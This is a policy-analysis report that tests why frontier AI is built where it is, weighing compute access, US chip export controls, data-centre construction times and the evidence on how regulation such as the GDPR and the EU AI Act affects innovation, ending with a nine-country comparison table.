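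China has built frontier AI without attracting many foreigners, but few countries have as many researchers of their own. In MacroPolo's 2022 data, 47% of top-tier researchers had earned their first degree in China and 28% worked there. For the United States, the figures were 18% and 42%. China could expand its research workforce by keeping more of its own graduates, while the United States would have to train many more researchers at home to replace those it now recruits from abroad.

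## Testing access to computing power

China has enough researchers of its own to build frontier models, but it has far less compute than the United States, and the American government has worked to maintain that gap. Access to compute may therefore be another reason frontier AI is built where it is. This explanation overlaps with capital, because a company with more money can usually buy or rent more chips, so the test is whether a well-funded company can still fail to get chips, electricity or a building permit in the country it prefers.

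### What a training run needs

Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of AI chips running together for weeks or months. Each chip combines processors, which do the arithmetic, with high-bandwidth memory, which supplies data fast enough to keep the processors busy.

A handful of companies control the supply of AI chips. Nvidia designs most of them, though Google and Amazon design their own. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes the processors and packages them with the memory, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* describes. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all the memory, which accounted for about two thirds of component costs by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Buyers want more than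 these companies can produce. The Institute for Progress (IFP) reports that Nvidia's chief executive expected to sell at least $1 trillion of Blackwell and Rubin chips through 2027 and still fall short of demand.

The chips also need a data centre. A local authority has to approve the building, and a grid operator has to connect it unless the owner generates power on site. If the site is outside the United States, the chip seller may need an export licence from the US Commerce Department.

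### Location, ownership and use

Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Manufacturers package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so researchers can use customs records to trace them to other countries. Yam News's *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成* (2026), a Taiwanese report on the estimates, adds that the American share of new compute rose to 78% in the first half of 2026. China's share is 18% by number of chips, but many of its chips are weak.

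Epoch AI estimates ownership separately, by taking chip makers' sales and assigning the chips to buyers using company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports. Five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Chinese companies owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or compute they rent abroad. Measured by electricity use, China's share was higher, at about 11.5%, because its chips need more power for the same work, according to Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*.

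Companies often train AI models on chips that other companies own. OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and owned very few of them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). It rented most of them from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google DeepMind used about 1.6 million, roughly a third of what Google owned. Google used the rest for its other products and for cloud customers, including Anthropic.

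Suppose a Chinese developer rents chips in Malaysia from a cloud company based in Singapore. That compute is Malaysian by location, Singaporean by ownership and Chinese by use. Such arrangements matter because Chinese companies have remote access to about 1 million H100-equivalents in foreign clouds in 2026, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*.

The wider supply chain has similar mismatches. In *AI supply chain country report*, Liu and Turobov (2026) found that Swiss companies hold nine positions in the AI supply chain, but only one of these activities takes place in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four, while its own companies hold one. A government can inspect what is on its territory and put pressure on companies with headquarters there, but Liu and Turobov caution that neither connection amounts to control.

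### American export controls

Pension rules and visa caps affect where AI is built as a side effect. American export controls on chips are meant to do so.

- October 2022: The Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell China chips above a set level of performance, or the equipment to make them. Nvidia responded with versions that fell just below the limit.
- October 2023: The department tightened the limit to cover those versions. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip for China, the H20.
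- January to May 2025: The outgoing Biden administration set quotas on chip exports to most of the world. The Trump administration dropped them before companies had to comply.
- April to July 2025: The Trump administration halted H20 sales to China and reversed its decision three months later, as Becher, in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*, recounts. China then restricted H20 imports itself.
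- December 2025: President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell approved Chinese customers the H200, a much stronger chip.
- November 2026: The Commerce Department extended the controls to foreign data centres that serve Chinese companies.

The Commerce Department set the terms for H200 sales to China in January 2026 and considers each licence application separately. IFP explains that officials must refuse a licence if the sale would divert chips from American customers. Sales of a chip to China can't exceed half the volume sold in the United States, an independent American laboratory has to test the chips, and the government takes 25% of their value.

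On paper, these terms allow large sales. The department approved the export of 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to China, including 150,000 for Tencent, according to Seyfferth's *USA genehmigten den Export von 879.000 KI-Chips nach China* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *US Approved Nearly 900,000 AI Chips Sales To China In Six Months* (2026) reported that the approvals came within six months.

Far fewer H200s have reached China than the US has approved. In July an American official said that only a "very small quantity" had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Beijing admits the chips case by case, and companies must keep most of their allowance outside the mainland (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November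 (cited in Crawford, 2026, *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?*). China's shortage of compute is therefore partly its own government's choice, probably to protect demand for Chinese chips.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had also brought about 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's compute. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

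The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), sellers now need a licence for chips going to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with a headquarters or parent company in China. The rule also restores licensing for several groups of countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, and extends it to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Buyers with an American headquarters are exempt in those last five countries.

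That exemption gives a developer a reason to keep its headquarters in the United States. An American company can equip a data centre in Singapore without a licence. If it moved its headquarters to Singapore, it would need the Commerce Department's permission to buy the same chips. But a commentary from Brookings, a Washington think tank, argues that extending chip controls to third countries would do little except isolate American companies from the world market.

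### Huawei's output

A country without American chips would have to turn to Huawei, China's main designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, so Huawei's output would equal 880,000 H100s, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million.

Epoch AI based the Huawei figure on how many chips the company could supply with memory from each of its sources, including old stockpiles and smuggled parts. Memory is the main bottleneck. If Huawei had only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The comparison uses the chips' rated speed, and the real gap is probably wider because Nvidia's software is better. Huawei makes up some of the difference by connecting more chips in a single system.

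If the 879,000 chips the United States approved were all H200s, they would provide about as much compute as Huawei's output for the year. Some are AMD chips, so the comparison is rough, but it shows how much compute Chinese developers lose when either government blocks a delivery.

Huawei's Horinger data centre is one of the largest AI data centres that Cottier and Bye (2026) found in China, but it has 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest American site, and only about 5% of the compute OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, they counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to estimate how much power the buildings could handle. They combined this with Huawei's chip sales to estimate that Horinger has compute equivalent to 81,000 H100 chips, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000.

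DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's new 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, according to TechNode (2026). That is half of the 950DTs Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. DeepSeek intends to use them to answer users' requests and has no current plans to train models on them.

Huawei has shelved its plans to sell AI chips worldwide because it can't meet demand in China (Shilov, 2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*). A developer that left the United States would therefore still depend on American-designed chips.

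### Power, permits and building times

Electricity limits the United States more than China. In 2024, China generated nearly two and a half times as much electricity as the United States, up from a third as much in 2000. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage* (Yew and Wen, 2026) describes this growth as a way for China to narrow the AI gap. But extra electricity can't replace missing chips, and China already has enough to run every chip it can plausibly make, according to *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026).

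A paper for the Carnegie Endowment estimates how long a large AI data centre takes to build in each of ten countries. The table shows five of them.

| | Months from approval to first operation | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | 22 | War in the region |
| United States | 24 | Queues for grid connections |
| United Kingdom | 34 | Queues for grid connections |
| South Korea | 40 | Late grid upgrades |
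| Germany | 42 | Congested grid |

These are rough medians that leave out buying land and early planning permission, and they don't show the large differences within countries. OpenAI powered up the first phase of its Texas site at Abilene in 13 months, and the American figure reflects places like Texas more than California.

Data centres can be built quickly in the United States largely because developers can avoid the grid. In 2024 new American power plants waited a median of 30 months for approval to connect, then took another 35 to start commercial operation. Many data centres therefore burn gas on site, which can save a year or more. Phillips-Robins and colleagues write that American timelines would otherwise look more like Germany's. This advantage may shrink, because GE Vernova, one of the largest makers of gas turbines, has sold out through 2028.

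In the UAE, officials can order state-owned utilities to prioritise AI. But the paper's estimate of 22 months doesn't account for the war with Iran, which has disrupted Emirati ports and raised insurance costs. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a long conflict would move the UAE from first to sixth among the ten countries when ranked by returns on a data centre.

A one-year wait costs a 100-megawatt American data centre about $550 million, or 5.5% of its value over its lifetime, which is more than the $441 million cost of doubling the price of electricity. By the same estimate, the extra 18 months in Germany would cost roughly $800 million per 100 megawatts, so a cheap power contract there would not make up for the wait.

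Announced projects make other regions look closer to the United States than they are. In 2025 the United States had about 75% of the world's high-performance AI compute in operation, and the EU had less than 5%. Europe 2031, a forecasting project, predicts that Europe will have about 2 gigawatts of AI data centres by the end of 2026 and almost 21 by 2031, but the later figure depends on companies building most of what they have announced. Announced projects total 5 gigawatts in the UAE and 3.5 in Saudi Arabia.

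The EU's planned "AI Gigafactories" show how far construction can lag behind an announcement. In June 2025, the European Commission received 76 expressions of interest in building them, and the Abilene site received its first chips. By December, Abilene was running about 100,000. By June 2026, construction of the gigafactories had not begun.

### What compute explains beyond money

Export permission and scarce electricity can't explain how the American lead began. Until October 2022, Chinese companies could buy the same Nvidia chips as American companies, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT the following month. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-4 that year on about 25,000 A100 chips, which need roughly 25 megawatts, and many countries could have supplied that much power. OpenAI did have an early advantage in compute, but it got this through an investor, Microsoft, which had built it a supercomputer with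 10,000 graphics chips by 2020.

Compute matters more to what has happened since. Tencent and ByteDance can afford Nvidia's best chips but can't legally import them. A German data-centre company can buy the chips but may still wait years for power. The UAE has money, energy and fast construction, but it needs American permission to import the chips. Money alone is not enough in any of these cases, so access to compute explains something that capital does not.

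The strongest evidence against computing power as the full explanation is that Chinese models trail the frontier by only four to nine months. Epoch AI's figures imply that all of China, including smuggled chips, had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, only slightly more than OpenAI alone used. If capability depended only on total computing power, China should be much further behind.

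One reason it isn't may be that training a single model takes a small part of a developer's compute. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a chip Nvidia designed to comply with the first export controls. OpenAI used about half its compute in 2025 to serve customers, and in 2024 it used most of its research compute for experiments rather than final training runs. A chip shortage may therefore limit how many customers a Chinese developer can serve, or how many ideas it can try, before it prevents the developer from training a good model. Chinese developers have also been able to learn from American models and rent foreign compute.

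The export controls are a poor natural experiment for measuring the effect of compute. China's lag has not clearly followed the changes in the rules. The controls may have done little, or China might have caught up without them. There is no similar country free of the controls to compare China with, and smuggling and remote access weakened the controls.

Access to compute is not enough to produce a leading developer either. European companies can buy advanced American chips, yet no European developer matches the leaders. A country also does not need large data centres of its own to produce good models. South Korea had no publicly known large cluster in operation by June 2026, according to Phillips-Robins and colleagues, but it ranked third for notable models in 2025.

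### Rebuilding a developer's compute abroad

OpenAI was using 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Moving all of that to Europe would take about as much capacity as the whole continent is likely to have at the end of 2026. Other companies are already using most of that capacity, so OpenAI would have to wait for new sites.

A first site would take about three years from approval in Britain and three and a half in Germany, plus the time to find land and get planning permission. Developers can build several sites at once or outbid other customers for ones already under construction, but three to five years is still a reasonable estimate for replacing a leading developer's compute in Europe. In the Gulf it might take two to three, if the United States licensed the chips and the war did not interfere. No developer has attempted such a move, so these estimates are based on how long individual projects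 take.

During that time, the developer's rivals would keep growing. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) found that the computing power of chips sold each quarter rises about 2.5-fold a year. A developer that spent three years rebuilding its original computing power would end up with a small fraction of its competitors'.

The same growth makes a gradual shift easier than a sudden one. OpenAI's power capacity rose from 0.6 gigawatts to 1.9 during 2025. If it had placed all of that year's new capacity abroad, about two thirds of its compute would have been outside the United States by December, without moving any existing chips. The obstacle would have been finding 1.3 gigawatts of foreign capacity ready to use. A government worried about losing data centres should therefore watch where developers sign new contracts, because few will ship existing chips overseas.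 Those chips usually belong to a cloud company, and the developer may have to keep paying for them under a long lease.

A developer could still move its researchers abroad, because they can use the chips remotely. Access to compute is therefore a strong reason to keep data centres in the United States, but a much weaker reason to keep researchers there.

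## Testing regulation itself

In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance told an international AI summit that the EU was "late to the race" because of its digital regulations, according to The Regulatory Review. Scarce risk capital, costly dismissals and slow grid connections could by themselves explain much of Europe's lag, but regulation could still add to it. Economists have measured how several laws affected innovation, and some of the best studies find real harm. These studies cover employment and privacy law, because safety rules for frontier AI are too new to have produced similar data.

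### The French 50-employee threshold

A French company takes on several legal duties when it reaches 50 employees. It has to set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of its payroll, establish a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. A company with 49 employees has none of these duties, so hiring one more person can be expensive.

*The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, by Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen, combines tax records and patents for 182,347 French companies from 1994 to 2007. The share of companies with a patent rises steadily with size, falls sharply just below 50 employees, then rises again more slowly. To check whether the rules that start at 50 employees caused this, the economists looked at exporters whose foreign markets had grown. On average, 10% growth in a company's export market led to about 1.1% more patents. Companies with 45 to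 49 employees responded much less, as one would expect if they were reluctant to cross the threshold.

The economists then used a model to estimate the effect on the whole economy. Above the threshold, patenting rises with company size at 94.9% of the rate below it. In the model, this ratio equals (1 − τ)², where τ is the cost of the regulation expressed as a tax on profit, so τ is about 2.6%. A tax of this size would reduce total innovation by 5.7% and annual economic growth from about 1.7% to 1.6%.

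The dip below 50 employees is solid evidence that the regulation discourages innovation, but the estimated loss of 5.7% is much less certain. Allowing for sampling error, the middle half of the estimates runs from about 1% to 10.5%. The estimate also depends on how quickly research becomes more expensive as a company does more of it, and plausible values for this give losses from 2.9% to 9.2%.

The loss also affects only patents for incremental improvements. A company that expects the extra duties seems to prefer an invention big enough to take it far beyond 50 employees. A similar rule might therefore do less harm to a laboratory attempting a large advance than to a company refining an existing product.

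### Venture investment after the GDPR

The EU adopted the GDPR in April 2016 and began enforcing it on 25 May 2018, with fines of up to 4% of a company's global revenue. *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2021) compared venture deals in Europe and the United States before and after these dates.

INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), a summary from the journal's publisher, reports that European companies made 26.1% fewer deals a month relative to American ones after GDPR enforcement began. The relative fall was about 31% for companies that relied heavily on data and 34% for early-stage deals. A comparison with the rest of the world gave similar results, so an American boom is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

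A relative fall can still exaggerate Europe's loss. If Europe and America each have 100 deals and investors move ten from Europe to America, Europe loses 10% of its deals but ends up with 18% fewer than America. The data also end in April 2019, less than a year after enforcement began, and the effect was largest in the first six months. Some investors may only have been waiting to see how regulators would apply the law.

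*How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter design, comparing industries that depend on personal data with industries that depend on it less, in Europe and the United States. This comparison removes the influence of anything that affected all European start-ups equally. Funding rounds with American investors and no European ones fell by 19.2% in the exposed European industries, relative to the comparison groups. American investors also led fewer rounds. Regulation can therefore worsen Europe's shortage of capital.

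### The missing apps

The largest estimates of harm come from mobile apps. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) followed 4.1 million apps on Google's Play Store from July 2016 to October 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared around the time the GDPR took effect, and the number of new apps fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that went on to reach 100,000 installations fell by 40%, so the law seems to have prevented successful apps as well as unsuccessful ones. The paper estimates that consumers would eventually lose about a third of the benefit they get from apps.

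The study's weakness is that it has no unaffected group for comparison. In the year after the GDPR took effect, 42.1% of apps made in the EU disappeared, but so did 38% to 50% of those made in six countries outside the EU, including India and Japan. Janßen and colleagues conclude that the law had effects far beyond Europe, but the figures would also fit a worldwide cause unrelated to the GDPR.

Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) suggested that a change in Google's own rules may have caused apps to disappear from its Play Store. Google announced in December 2017 that apps would have to support newer versions of Android, and it removed those whose developers had not updated them. The Play Store lost 116,654 apps in a single day, more than a month before the GDPR took effect. The number of apps on Apple's store stayed level that quarter and fell only slightly in the next.

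This criticism badly weakens the claim that the GDPR removed a third of existing apps. It weakens the finding about new apps less, because Janßen and colleagues show that the number of new apps roughly halved on Apple's store too. They also surveyed 650 German developers, and one in 11 said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The apps that disappeared had only about 3% of the market, but the developers' decisions not to launch are good evidence that fewer apps entered it. None of these GDPR studies measures whether established companies moved abroad.

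### American companies under European law

Bradford attributes Europe's lag mainly to causes other than digital regulation. One reason to agree is that the GDPR protects people in the EU wherever the company handling their data has its headquarters. Google and Meta must obey it in Paris just as a French company does, yet they dominate much of the European market.

But the same law can be a heavier burden for a European company. A French start-up usually finds its first customers at home, so the GDPR covers nearly all of its early sales. An American start-up can grow large under American law before it hires anyone to deal with European rules. The equal treatment of companies in Paris therefore weakens the case against the GDPR but does not refute it.

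### When rules prompt innovation

In 1991 Michael Porter, a professor at Harvard Business School, argued that strict environmental rules can lead companies to innovate. For example, a factory that has to cut pollution may discover a process that also uses less energy. Meyers and de Streel (2026), in *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, distinguish three versions of what economists now call the Porter hypothesis:

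- Narrow: rules change the direction of innovation without necessarily increasing it.
- Weak: rules trigger some kinds of innovation that would not otherwise have happened.
- Strong: the resulting innovation makes companies, and perhaps the whole economy, more productive.

Meyers and de Streel find reasonable evidence for the narrow and weak versions, but economists still dispute the strong one. The EU's carbon market provides one of the better tests, because it covers large industrial plants but not small ones. In *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change* (2016), Raphael Calel and Antoine Dechezleprêtre compared companies in the market with similar companies outside it. They estimated that the market increased low-carbon patents at the regulated companies by as much as 10%, without reducing their other patents. In an earlier American study, *Environmental Regulation and Innovation*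 (1997), Adam Jaffe and Karen Palmer found that industries spent more on research after their pollution costs rose, but did not patent more.

Very few studies have tested the hypothesis on digital regulation. Meyers and de Streel think digital rules are more likely than environmental ones to cost more than they contribute, partly because important inventions often come from unexpected companies. The GDPR did not produce the thriving privacy-technology industry that lawmakers wanted, although the European Commission defended the law as good for innovation. Amazon and Microsoft were among the organisations that supported Meyers and de Streel's paper, although it also says that rules against dominant companies can help innovation.

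Some technology rules have helped European companies. Meyers and de Streel credit the EU's decision to require a single mobile-phone standard, GSM, with helping Nokia and Ericsson become world leaders in network equipment in the 1990s. Soares (2026) compared European cryptocurrency start-ups with similar companies in California, Hong Kong and Singapore, and estimated that the EU's new crypto law increased the European start-ups' quarterly venture funding by 7% to 9%. Funding may have risen because investors welcomed knowing what was legal. But the only clear gain was in late-stage funding, and the comparison covers only a few years in a volatile industry.

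The weak version of the hypothesis is the most plausible for frontier AI. A duty to test models and protect them from theft would create demand for better tests and security. It might also direct research towards models that are easier to control. These changes would not necessarily make models more capable, so a country could gain a safety industry and still lose some ground in frontier AI.

### European law and the growth of frontier AI

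Two European laws are most often blamed for the lag, and their dates rule out some explanations. *Between Innovation and Oversight* (2025) reports that the AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with full enforcement planned for 2027. The Act's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025.

| | European law | Frontier developers |
|---|---|---|
| 2010–2015 | The Commission proposes the GDPR (2012) | DeepMind starts in London (2010), Google buys it (2014), OpenAI starts (2015) |
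| 2016–2020 | The EU adopts the GDPR (2016) and starts enforcing it (2018) | OpenAI develops its first three GPT models (2018–2020) |
| 2021–2023 | The Commission proposes the AI Act (2021) | Anthropic starts (2021), ChatGPT comes out (2022), Mistral, DeepSeek and Moonshot start (2023) |
| 2024–2025 | The AI Act enters into force (2024), and its duties for general-purpose models begin (2025) | DeepSeek releases R1 (2025) |

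The AI Act came too late to explain how the American lead began. OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 when the Commission proposed the Act. The original proposal dealt mostly with particular uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring, and lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models during the negotiations, after ChatGPT came out. Mistral's founders started their company in Paris in the middle of those negotiations, so the prospect of the law didn't stop them.

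The GDPR is harder to rule out. OpenAI started before the EU adopted it, but nearly all the growth of frontier AI came after it took effect in 2018. The law could have weakened European companies that might have funded frontier research or produced the founders of AI labs. However, Europe had no company like Google or Facebook before 2018, so at most the law widened an existing gap.

### China's approval process

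China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China. If a service could influence public opinion, the developer must carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. In practice, officials also test the model before the public can use it.

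A technical standard published in February 2024 describes the assessment. The developer prepares at least 2,000 test questions and puts at least 1,000 of them to the model, which must give acceptable answers to 90%. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it is not supposed to answer. The tests cover discrimination, privacy and commercial violations, but political censorship is a large part of them. By the end of March 2025 the regulator had registered 346 services.

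DeepSeek and Moonshot both started in the year these rules took effect and went on to build some of the best Chinese models. This is strong evidence that a binding approval process doesn't always destroy an industry.

China's experience is much weaker evidence that the rules did not hold developers back. Nobody can observe how quickly Chinese AI would have developed without them. Chinese developers also have a protected home market, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in mainland China. A Chinese developer waiting for approval loses few customers to foreign companies, and its domestic rivals have to go through the same process.

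The Measures also exempt research and development that a company does not offer to the public, so Baidu could keep improving ERNIE Bot during the months it waited for permission to release it. A rule requiring approval before training would be a different kind of burden, and China's experience is weak evidence of what its effects would be.

### Early evidence on the AI Act

Europeans get some AI models later than Americans. *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, from the research organisation GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), examined 375 language models that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic released between June 2018 and May 2026. According to Figueiredo (2026), in *GDPR — not AI Act — delayed release of frontier AI in Europe*, 11% of the models (about 41) reached the EU late or not at all, compared with 7% (about 26) for Britain.

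The researchers attributed most of the regulatory delays to the GDPR and found no strong evidence that the AI Act had caused any. The British figure supports this, because Britain kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU but is not subject to the AI Act. Technology companies, however, most often blame data protection rules, the AI Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates the largest online platforms, according to Euronews (2026).

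It is too early to conclude that the AI Act won't delay models. Its duties for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the eight-year period, and the Commission could not fine developers for breaking them until August 2026.

Evidence about investment is harder to interpret. According to *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?* (2026), AI venture capital in the 27 member states had not risen above its 2021 level by 2025. The Commission proposed the Act in 2021, but 2021 was also the peak of a worldwide venture capital boom that ended when interest rates rose. Very large deals make up about 73% of global AI investment by value, so a few companies can change a country's total.

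Early research on start-ups is inconclusive too. One comparison suggests that the number of new AI start-ups in the EU fell relative to the United States after the Commission proposed the Act. The rush to found American companies after ChatGPT could explain part of that relative fall. In healthcare, the proposal seems to have had no lasting effect on AI patents or approvals of AI medical devices.

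In a survey of small technology companies by the App Association, a trade group, nearly 60% of European and British developers reported delayed launches. More than a third said they had removed or downgraded features to comply with regulation. Semafor's *Europe’s AI rules slow tech startups while US speeds ahead, report finds* adds that 60% had made no such changes. These companies mostly build products with other developers' models. The association also campaigns against rules that burden its members. The survey is useful evidence of what the companies experience, but it can't show how many delays the AI Act caused.

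### Delayed release and delayed development

A model can be released late in Europe without having been developed late. Apple held back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU in 2024, and Taylor Wessing (2024), a law firm, describes reports that Apple was worried about the Digital Markets Act. Apple had already developed the features. It launched them in the United States that October and on iPhones in the EU about five months later.

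Data protection law can come closer to affecting development, because it restricts what data developers may train on. In 2024 Meta planned to train its AI on Europeans' public posts on Facebook and Instagram. It paused the plan after Ireland's data protection regulator objected, according to CEPA, a Washington think tank. The pause didn't stop Meta from training Llama 3.1, its most capable model up to then, which it released that July, though it may have left the model weaker on European languages and culture.

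A late release hurts the companies and people waiting for the model, who must work with older tools, and local start-ups can't build products on the newest models. But the researchers who made the model can already be working on the next one. A release delay threatens a country's position at the frontier mainly if it costs the country's developers enough revenue to slow their research, or if it stops them from using a finished model to build the next one.

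### Why fixed costs favour large companies

Many compliance costs are roughly the same for a large company as for a small one. Suppose a rule requires a legal and testing team that costs $10 million a year. OpenAI, with annual revenue of $25 billion in early 2026, would spend 0.04% of its revenue on the team. Mistral, with $400 million, would spend 2.5%, and a start-up with $20 million would spend 50%. The rule could therefore protect OpenAI from new competitors even though it raises OpenAI's costs.

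The GDPR had this kind of effect. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers a week after enforcement began. The websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than large ones, and a standard measure of market concentration rose by 17%. Most of the change had disappeared by the end of 2018. Meyers and de Streel recommend being especially sceptical when large, established companies call for deregulation and smaller, younger ones oppose it.

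Lawmakers can avoid much of the problem by exempting small companies. As the French study shows, some companies may then stay small to keep the exemption. Staying small is less attractive in frontier AI because, if the rule starts at a certain amount of training compute, a company that stays below the limit has to give up competing with the most capable models.

The GDPR studies probably overstate what compliance would cost a frontier developer. Many of the missing apps would have earned too little to cover a few thousand euros in legal fees. A new frontier laboratory with $500 million would spend 2% of it on the $10 million team, far less than on compute.

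The effect on investors may transfer better. A large fund can hesitate to back a company whose legal duties are unclear, even if compliance turns out to cost little. Unlike a fixed cost, delay also doesn't become trivial as a company grows. If a rule holds back a new model by three months, a developer with $25 billion in revenue has more sales at risk than one with $400 million. For the largest developers, the length and predictability of any wait for approval will therefore matter much more than the cost of the paperwork.

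## Weighing the explanations country by country

Most of the evidence on each cause compares two or three places, or follows one country through a change in its law. Comparing nine countries at once is cruder, but it quickly exposes an explanation that fits only the countries its supporters had in mind. Haag (2025), in *The State of AI Competition in Advanced Economies*, warns that the usual country rankings blend many measures into one score, so the result depends on how much weight each measure gets. The table below therefore keeps the causes apart. Its entries come from these sources:

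- **Risk capital** is private AI investment from 2013 to 2025, from Stanford HAI's *Economy* (2026). It leaves out state money, which matters most for China and the Emirates.
- **Cost of failure** is the restructuring cost per dismissed employee, in months of salary, from Coatanlem and Coste's 2025 study. They give no figure for four of the countries.
- **Openness to foreign talent** is a main visa route for skilled workers, from each country's immigration rules, with the year it began or last changed.
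- **Compute** combines several sources. The American and Chinese shares of compute added since 2022 are Epoch AI's, from October 2026. "Marginal" describes a country's share of AI supercomputing in spring 2025, according to Epoch AI for France, Germany and Japan and *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) for Britain. The Canadian entry is from Phillips-Robins and colleagues (June 2026), the Emirati one from Epoch AI's 2025 list of planned sites, and the Swiss one from the national supercomputing centre (2024).
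- **Binding AI rules** are those in force or signed by the end of 2025, from Stanford HAI's *Policy and Governance* (2026) and the countries' own laws.
- **Frontier output** is the number of notable models in 2025, from Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026). This edition uses data from 22 April 2026 and replaces the earlier counts of 50 American and 30 Chinese models. At most one of DeepMind's models counts as British.

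| | Risk capital | Cost of failure | Openness to foreign talent | Compute | Binding AI rules | Frontier output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $757.3 billion | 7 | H-1B lottery, weighted by pay (2026) | 72% | State laws such as California's SB 53 (2025) | 59 |
| China | $131.8 billion | No figure | K visa (2025) | About 10% | Assessment before public release (2023), labels on AI content (2025) | 35 |
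| Britain | $34.1 billion | 18 | Global Talent visa (2020) | Marginal | None on frontier AI | 1 |
| France | $15.6 billion | 38 | EU Blue Card (2021) | Marginal | EU AI Act duties (2025) | 1 |
| Germany | $17.2 billion | 31 | EU Blue Card (2021) | Marginal | EU AI Act duties (2025) | 0 |
| Switzerland | $4.7 billion | 2.5 | Free movement from the EU (2002), quotas for others | One large public machine | None on frontier AI | 0 |
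| Canada | $19.6 billion | No figure | Express Entry (2015) | In the top four of ten countries for returns on a data centre | None, after a bill lapsed in 2025 | 1 |
| Japan | $7.0 billion | No figure | Points-based visa (2012) | Marginal | Promotion law without penalties (2025) | None listed |
| United Arab Emirates | $4.2 billion | No figure | Golden Visa (2019) | 5-gigawatt campus planned | None on frontier AI | None listed |

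### Countries that break a single-cause account

Japan regulates AI lightly but has no leading developer. Its 2025 AI law creates a strategy headquarters under the prime minister and sets no penalties for developers. Since 2019 its copyright law has let developers train on most protected works without permission, as OpenAI asked the British government to allow. But Japan attracted less than 1% as much private AI investment as the United States. It also has few researchers. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development* (2026) counts 6,280 AI authors and inventors in Japan and 9,980 in Switzerland, which has about one-fourteenth of Japan's population. Japanese courts overturn dismissals that lack reasonable grounds, so closing a project is probably expensive. Any of these three obstacles could explain Japan's low output, so its example can't show that strict rules would have been harmless.

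Switzerland is the clearest problem for the view that cheap dismissals are enough to make a country a base for frontier AI developers. It has 110 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people, compared with 65 in the United States. *The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, reproduces a count by The Economist that places Switzerland among the ten countries with the most first authors at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. Foreign developers hire these people in Switzerland. OpenAI, for example, recruited three researchers from Google DeepMind's Zurich office in late 2024 and then opened its own office in the city.

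Switzerland's own best-known model, Apertus, is far from the frontier. Two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released it in September 2025. Part of the problem is the country's small size. Switzerland has attracted about $520 of AI investment per person, slightly more than Britain's $490, but a frontier model costs as much to train in a small country as in a large one. All $4.7 billion invested in Swiss AI over 13 years would pay for a gigawatt of compute for about four months at the price OpenAI agreed with Oracle.

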